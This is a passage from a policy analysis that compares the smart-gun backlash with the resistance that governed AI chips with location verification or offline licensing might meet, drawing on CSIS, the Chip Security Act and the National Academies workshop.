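Adding a penalty of 30 at that point drives away 80 people who hardly mind the control. The protesters who called gun shops in 2014 had the same effect on people mildly interested in an iP1. By contrast, if buyers of the controlled product also got a reward worth 15, such as quicker export approvals, an advantage of 30 would be enough to keep the risky buyers too.

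Keeping risky buyers as customers helps only if the control still works after the sale. *Owner-Authorized Handguns*, a National Academies workshop report, includes a warning about this from Paul Blackman of the NRA's lobbying arm. He said that Smith and Wesson once put a safety catch in the grip of its revolvers, but buyers disabled it and the company eventually left it off. If removing the control from an AI chip costs 2 percent of the chip's price, a risky buyer will buy the governed chip and remove the control, however far the chip is ahead of its rivals.

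For most gun owners, a smart gun has been a worse buy than a standard handgun. Biofire's pistol costs two to three times as much, according to Blocher and Buccafusco, and many owners see little need for the lock. These people would not have bought one even if nobody had protested. But for a family with a teenager and an unlocked gun, a smart gun could be the better buy, and a moderate penalty from the backlash could still cancel that advantage. This would explain why protests kept smart guns from some people who wanted them, and why sales seem to have stayed small after the protests faded.

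Leading AI chips start from a much better position than smart guns did, because they have a large advantage over the ungoverned alternatives. Nobody has measured that advantage or either group's aversion, so the model can't predict whether the risky buyers would stay. The table compares the causes of the backlash.

| Cause | Smart guns | Leading AI chips | Expected resistance to governed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
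| Uncontrolled substitutes | Plentiful and cheaper | Slower or hard to get | Much weaker, for now |
| Whom the control restrains | Strangers | The owner | Stronger |
| Buyers | Tens of millions of people | Mostly companies | Less boycotting, more bargaining |
| Where outsiders can apply pressure | Local shops | Governments and a few makers | Weaker, except where a government objects |
| Voluntary adoption leading to compulsion | One sale could start a ban | Regulators could add controls later | Weaker among buyers, still present among makers |
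| Cost of a false refusal | Possibly a death | A false alarm or idle computers | Weaker for location checks |
| Old stock | Works for decades | Loses value quickly | Weaker |

### Substitutes and price

Price was a large part of the smart gun's problem, and it should matter much less for chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that a company like Nvidia could add location verification with a firmware update costing under $1 million and a network of trusted servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the company exported a million AI chips a year, that would come to less than $14 a chip, and these chips typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Controls that need new hardware would cost more, and CSIS warns that they might also slow the chip or increase its power use.

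CSIS expects that chipmakers in Europe and Israel could win customers who dislike American oversight by presenting themselves as neutral suppliers. It doesn't name one whose chips could replace Nvidia's, so this is a prediction about later years. Today the more important substitutes may be Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover American cloud companies operating abroad, so a customer who wants to avoid the location check might be able to rent the same chip without it from one of them, and the governed chip would offer that customer no advantage.

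### A control on the owner

The workshop also discussed an idea very close to location verification. Philip Cook, an economist at Duke University, suggested building locators into guns, like the Lojack system for cars, and thought insurers could encourage owners to choose them by offering a discount. Blackman, the NRA's researcher, objected that the police could use even these optional locators to confiscate guns that nobody had stolen. Unlike a smart gun's lock, which serves the owner, a locator could help the authorities act against the owner.

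Every governance feature on a chip is more like the locator than the lock. Such features should matter most to people who plan to move or use chips illegally. A company that keeps its chips where it promised loses little by proving it, and may even like software that also finds faulty hardware.

Ordinary buyers still have some reasons to dislike chips with governance features. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location checks would create new security vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Foreign governments may also dislike depending on Washington. CSIS compares the chip bill to the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have dropped or reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they worried about American control through its software, though none of them is likely to smuggle jets to an enemy of the United States. They also cited rising costs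 and a wish for strategic autonomy, so the case doesn't show how much the software alone mattered.

### Who can punish a buyer

Gun buyers are numerous, but the most committed collectors buy so much that a shop can lose a lot of business by offending even a few of them. Economists estimated that Americans made about 37 million gun purchases in 2020, according to a Cato Institute summary of their work. Blocher and Buccafusco cite a finding that gun owners had an average of 4.9 guns each in 2015.

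The main customers for AI chips are companies, which seldom care how another company's data center is monitored. They have no reason to threaten chip resellers, as some gun owners threatened dealers who planned to sell smart guns. They can bargain with Nvidia or lobby Congress, and the softer text of the Chip Security Act suggests that this works. The largest cloud companies also design some of their own chips, which gives them an alternative that neoclouds lack.

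Pressure on buyers in the chip market comes mainly from governments and Nvidia. In the model, Chinese officials' warnings about the H20 count as a penalty, and the partner status that Nvidia reportedly gives to monitored cloud providers counts as a reward. Nvidia can also make demands while its chips are scarce. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud providers scrambled in early November after Nvidia told them to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. One reaction was that the rule "will definitely hurt business."

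A government also hurts itself when it applies pressure, whereas the protesters who called Engage Armament lost nothing when a parent in Maryland went without an iP1. When Beijing discourages its AI companies from buying a good chip, they fall behind, so it should relent as the chip's advantage grows. Its later approval of the far more powerful H200 fits this prediction.

### Fear of the next rule

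Many gun owners feared that smart guns would lead to a ban on ordinary ones, and New Jersey's trigger clause gave them good reason. No chip proposal has a similar clause. The closest parallel is the Chip Security Act's series of follow-up studies, which could lead to stronger controls. The 2025 bill also called for annual reviews over three years. Buying a governed chip would not trigger any of these measures, so one customer has no reason to stop another from buying one.

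Makers do have a reason to be cautious, because a company that proved a stronger control practical would make it easier for Commerce to require it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia belongs to the association, although by Representative Foster's account it had privately called the tracking feasible. This fits a fear that demonstrating a control will lead to a mandate, but it is also ordinary lobbying. Nvidia had by then already announced software that could locate its chips, so the fear can't have been very strong.

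### When the control is wrong

A smart gun that fails to unlock can get its owner killed, while a location check that can't disable a chip can only raise a false alarm. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centers have no outside internet connection for security reasons, so a missing signal often has an innocent explanation. If 100,000 chips report every day and 1 in 10,000 wrongly appears to be missing, someone has to investigate 10 cases a day, but the false alarms don't shut down any chips.

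Offline licensing could interrupt work. In a large training run, thousands of chips wait for each other's results, so one stopped chip can halt them all. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips, each chip needs a new license every week, and 1 renewal in 10,000 fails. That failure rate would be excellent for a smart gun. But if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent, so failed renewals would interrupt this run in most weeks.

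The cost would still be bearable. At $2 an hour for each chip, an hour's interruption wastes $20,000, compared with about $3.4 million for a week of computing, and operators already plan for broken hardware. The greater danger is that a country's licenses could all lapse at once, if the issuer refused to renew them during a trade dispute. A 30-day stop would cost the same operator $14.4 million in lost computing, and spare chips would not help if they needed licenses too. Foreign buyers will therefore care more about who issues the licenses than about the average failure rate.

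### Old stock and resale

A control on new products leaves the old ones in use, and it can also fail when someone resells a new one. Cook and Leitzel's *“Smart” Guns* (2002), an economic paper, argues that the effects of favoring or requiring smart guns would depend on how hard it is to transfer the "key," or whatever lets a person fire the gun. In their ideal design, a transfer would require special equipment that the authorities could monitor, so a stolen or illegally resold gun would be useless to its new holder.

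Many designs fall short of this. Cook told the National Academies workshop that someone selling a gun that works with a ring or bracelet could include it in the sale. A biometric gun would be harder to pass on because somebody would have to reprogram it. Transfers matter because many guns used in crime have changed hands since they left the shop. In one survey he cited, only 25 percent of prisoners who had a gun when arrested had bought it from a dealer. About 30 percent had bought it on the black market or the street, and 10 percent had stolen it.

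Offline licensing is close to Cook and Leitzel's ideal, since the issuer could refuse a license to a new holder it didn't trust. Location verification is weaker because a chip can be sold or rented out without moving. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same either way. Commerce's November 2026 rule addresses this gap separately. According to Faisal, it requires data centers abroad to have a license if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China.

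The stock of ordinary guns is a harder problem. Cook estimated it at about 70 million handguns, when Americans were buying 1.7 million new ones a year. If every new handgun from then on had been a smart gun and no old ones had worn out, smart guns would have made up 1.7*t* / (70 + 1.7*t*) of all handguns after *t* years, and reaching half would have taken 41 years.

AI chips should turn over much faster than guns. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has governance features, the share of computing power without those features halves each year, even if nobody retires an old chip.

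| Years after the control becomes universal on new products | Smart guns' share of handguns | Governed chips' share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% |
| 10 | 20% | 99.9% |

The doubling is an assumption, and the last column could mislead because the share of ungoverned computing power shrinks in this example but the amount doesn't. Someone who needs a fixed amount for a dangerous project could still use the old chips ten years later if they still worked, and better software might let those chips do more. Old chips are a smaller problem for controls on the most advanced training, which uses more computing power each year.

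Opponents of gun control often argue that new rules are futile because people already own so many guns. *Smart Guns/Foolish Legislators*, an article on Kopel's website, imagined 20 million smart guns alongside 250 million ordinary ones after ten years and asked whether the new designs would change people's safety habits. Cook and Leitzel (1996) answered the general futility argument in *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*. Careers in violent crime are usually short, so each new group of offenders has to get guns. If the supply of new guns stopped, used guns would cost more and fewer offenders would have one. Cook added at the workshop that criminals disproportionately use newer handguns, so a rule for new guns could affect crime sooner than the table suggests.

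A requirement on new AI chips should likewise raise the price of old ungoverned ones. This would make risky projects more expensive, but it would also tempt ordinary companies to sell their old chips to the highest bidder. Cook thought that requiring owners to retrofit ordinary handguns when they resold them would greatly speed up the spread of smart guns, but he called that the most radical of his options. Location checks have an advantage here because a software update can add them to some chips already in use.

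### What the comparison predicts

These causes lead to different predictions for different features. Measuring the price gap between otherwise identical chips with and without governance features would help test them all. If used chips without a location check sold for 5 percent more, some buyers would be paying that much to avoid the check.

If one maker adopts a feature alone, the result depends on its lead over its rivals. Nvidia's lead is far larger than Smith and Wesson's was in 2000, so most neoclouds would probably accept the feature. The risky ones may switch if another company sells a good enough chip without it. One sign of this would be foreign neoclouds shifting their orders to AMD while American cloud companies in the same countries did not. Shorter waiting times for Nvidia's chips might be another sign.

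**If every American maker adopts governance features**, ordinary buyers should keep buying American chips, because their only alternatives would be foreign chips and old ones. Risky buyers would have to choose between foreign chips, old chips, smuggling and renting. Exports would hold steady, used chips from before the rule would become more expensive, and Huawei would find new customers mainly among companies that had trouble passing American checks. This prediction would be wrong if ordinary cloud companies with clean records also moved to Huawei in large numbers.

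**A trigger clause makes a feature compulsory once someone offers it.** If a law on AI chips had one, chipmakers would probably hold the feature back, and their trade groups would probably say it doesn't work. Buyers who dislike the control would also have a reason to obstruct the first company to offer it, though probably through lobbyists rather than threats. A working prototype that no company sells would be a sign of this delay. A fixed deadline would probably cause less of it.

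**If the feature only reports location**, most buyers should complain about the paperwork but install it, particularly if it speeds up approvals. The few refusals should come mostly from companies that can't or won't account for their chips. Risky users would shift toward renting chips in permitted countries, where the reported location would be correct but wouldn't show who is using the chips. Investigators should therefore find fewer smuggled chips and more shell companies renting computing power. If many ordinary neoclouds refused the feature, or paid much more for chips without it, they would be more averse to it than this comparison assumes.

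**If the feature can stop the chip**, resistance should be much greater and should spread to buyers with nothing to hide. If their aversion rose from 5 to 35, a product with an advantage of 30 would lose all of them, as it did when outsiders imposed a penalty. Foreign governments would be the most likely to object, perhaps by banning such chips from public data centers or paying extra for slower chips without the feature. A license issuer that the U.S. government did not control might reassure them. The Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, but it does not forbid them either, and a cautious foreign buyer would notice that. *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" them.

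The predictions about location checks and about a rule that covers all American makers are the most certain, because they depend mainly on the lack of good substitutes. The prediction about features that can stop a chip is less certain, because nobody has tried to sell an AI chip that a regulator could switch off.

### Objections to the comparison

The smart-gun backlash had only three main episodes, all in one country, and each had several causes at once, so no statistical method could separate the causes. Even specialists can mix them up. Blocher and Buccafusco describe the boycott of Smith and Wesson as part of the backlash to New Jersey's law, although it happened two years before the law passed. This comparison therefore can't measure how much of the resistance came from substitutes and how much from price, but it can still draw on what people demonstrably did. For example, the shops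 that dropped the iP1 show that a penalty can work even when the law requires nothing of the people it falls on.

Buyers of guns and chips also differ. For many Americans a gun is part of their identity, and some punished Smith and Wesson because they felt betrayed. A cloud company is more likely to compare costs. The model accounts for this with a lower aversion for companies, but it has no good way to represent governments, which can create new alternatives. Gun protesters could switch to existing guns such as the Glock. China can spend years and billions of dollars building a substitute for Nvidia's chips, and CSIS says that Beijing has already used American export controls to justify large investments in domestic chipmakers. A control that reduces sales only slightly at first could therefore reduce them much more later, by helping to create the competitor that buyers now lack. This is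 the most serious objection, because the lack of a substitute is the cause that most favors governed chips.

The Constitution protects an individual right to own guns, but no foreign company has a comparable right to American chips. Many gun owners feared losing their right permanently. Blackman told the workshop that Bermuda had called in registered guns decades earlier as a temporary measure and never returned them. Chip buyers have less at stake, which should make them easier to satisfy. But they can still fear a later, harsher rule, and foreign buyers can't vote out the officials who would write it.

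The smart-gun record is therefore a poor guide to how many customers a chip with governance features would lose. It is better for predicting which customers would leave first and which kinds of rules would give other people a reason to drive the rest away.
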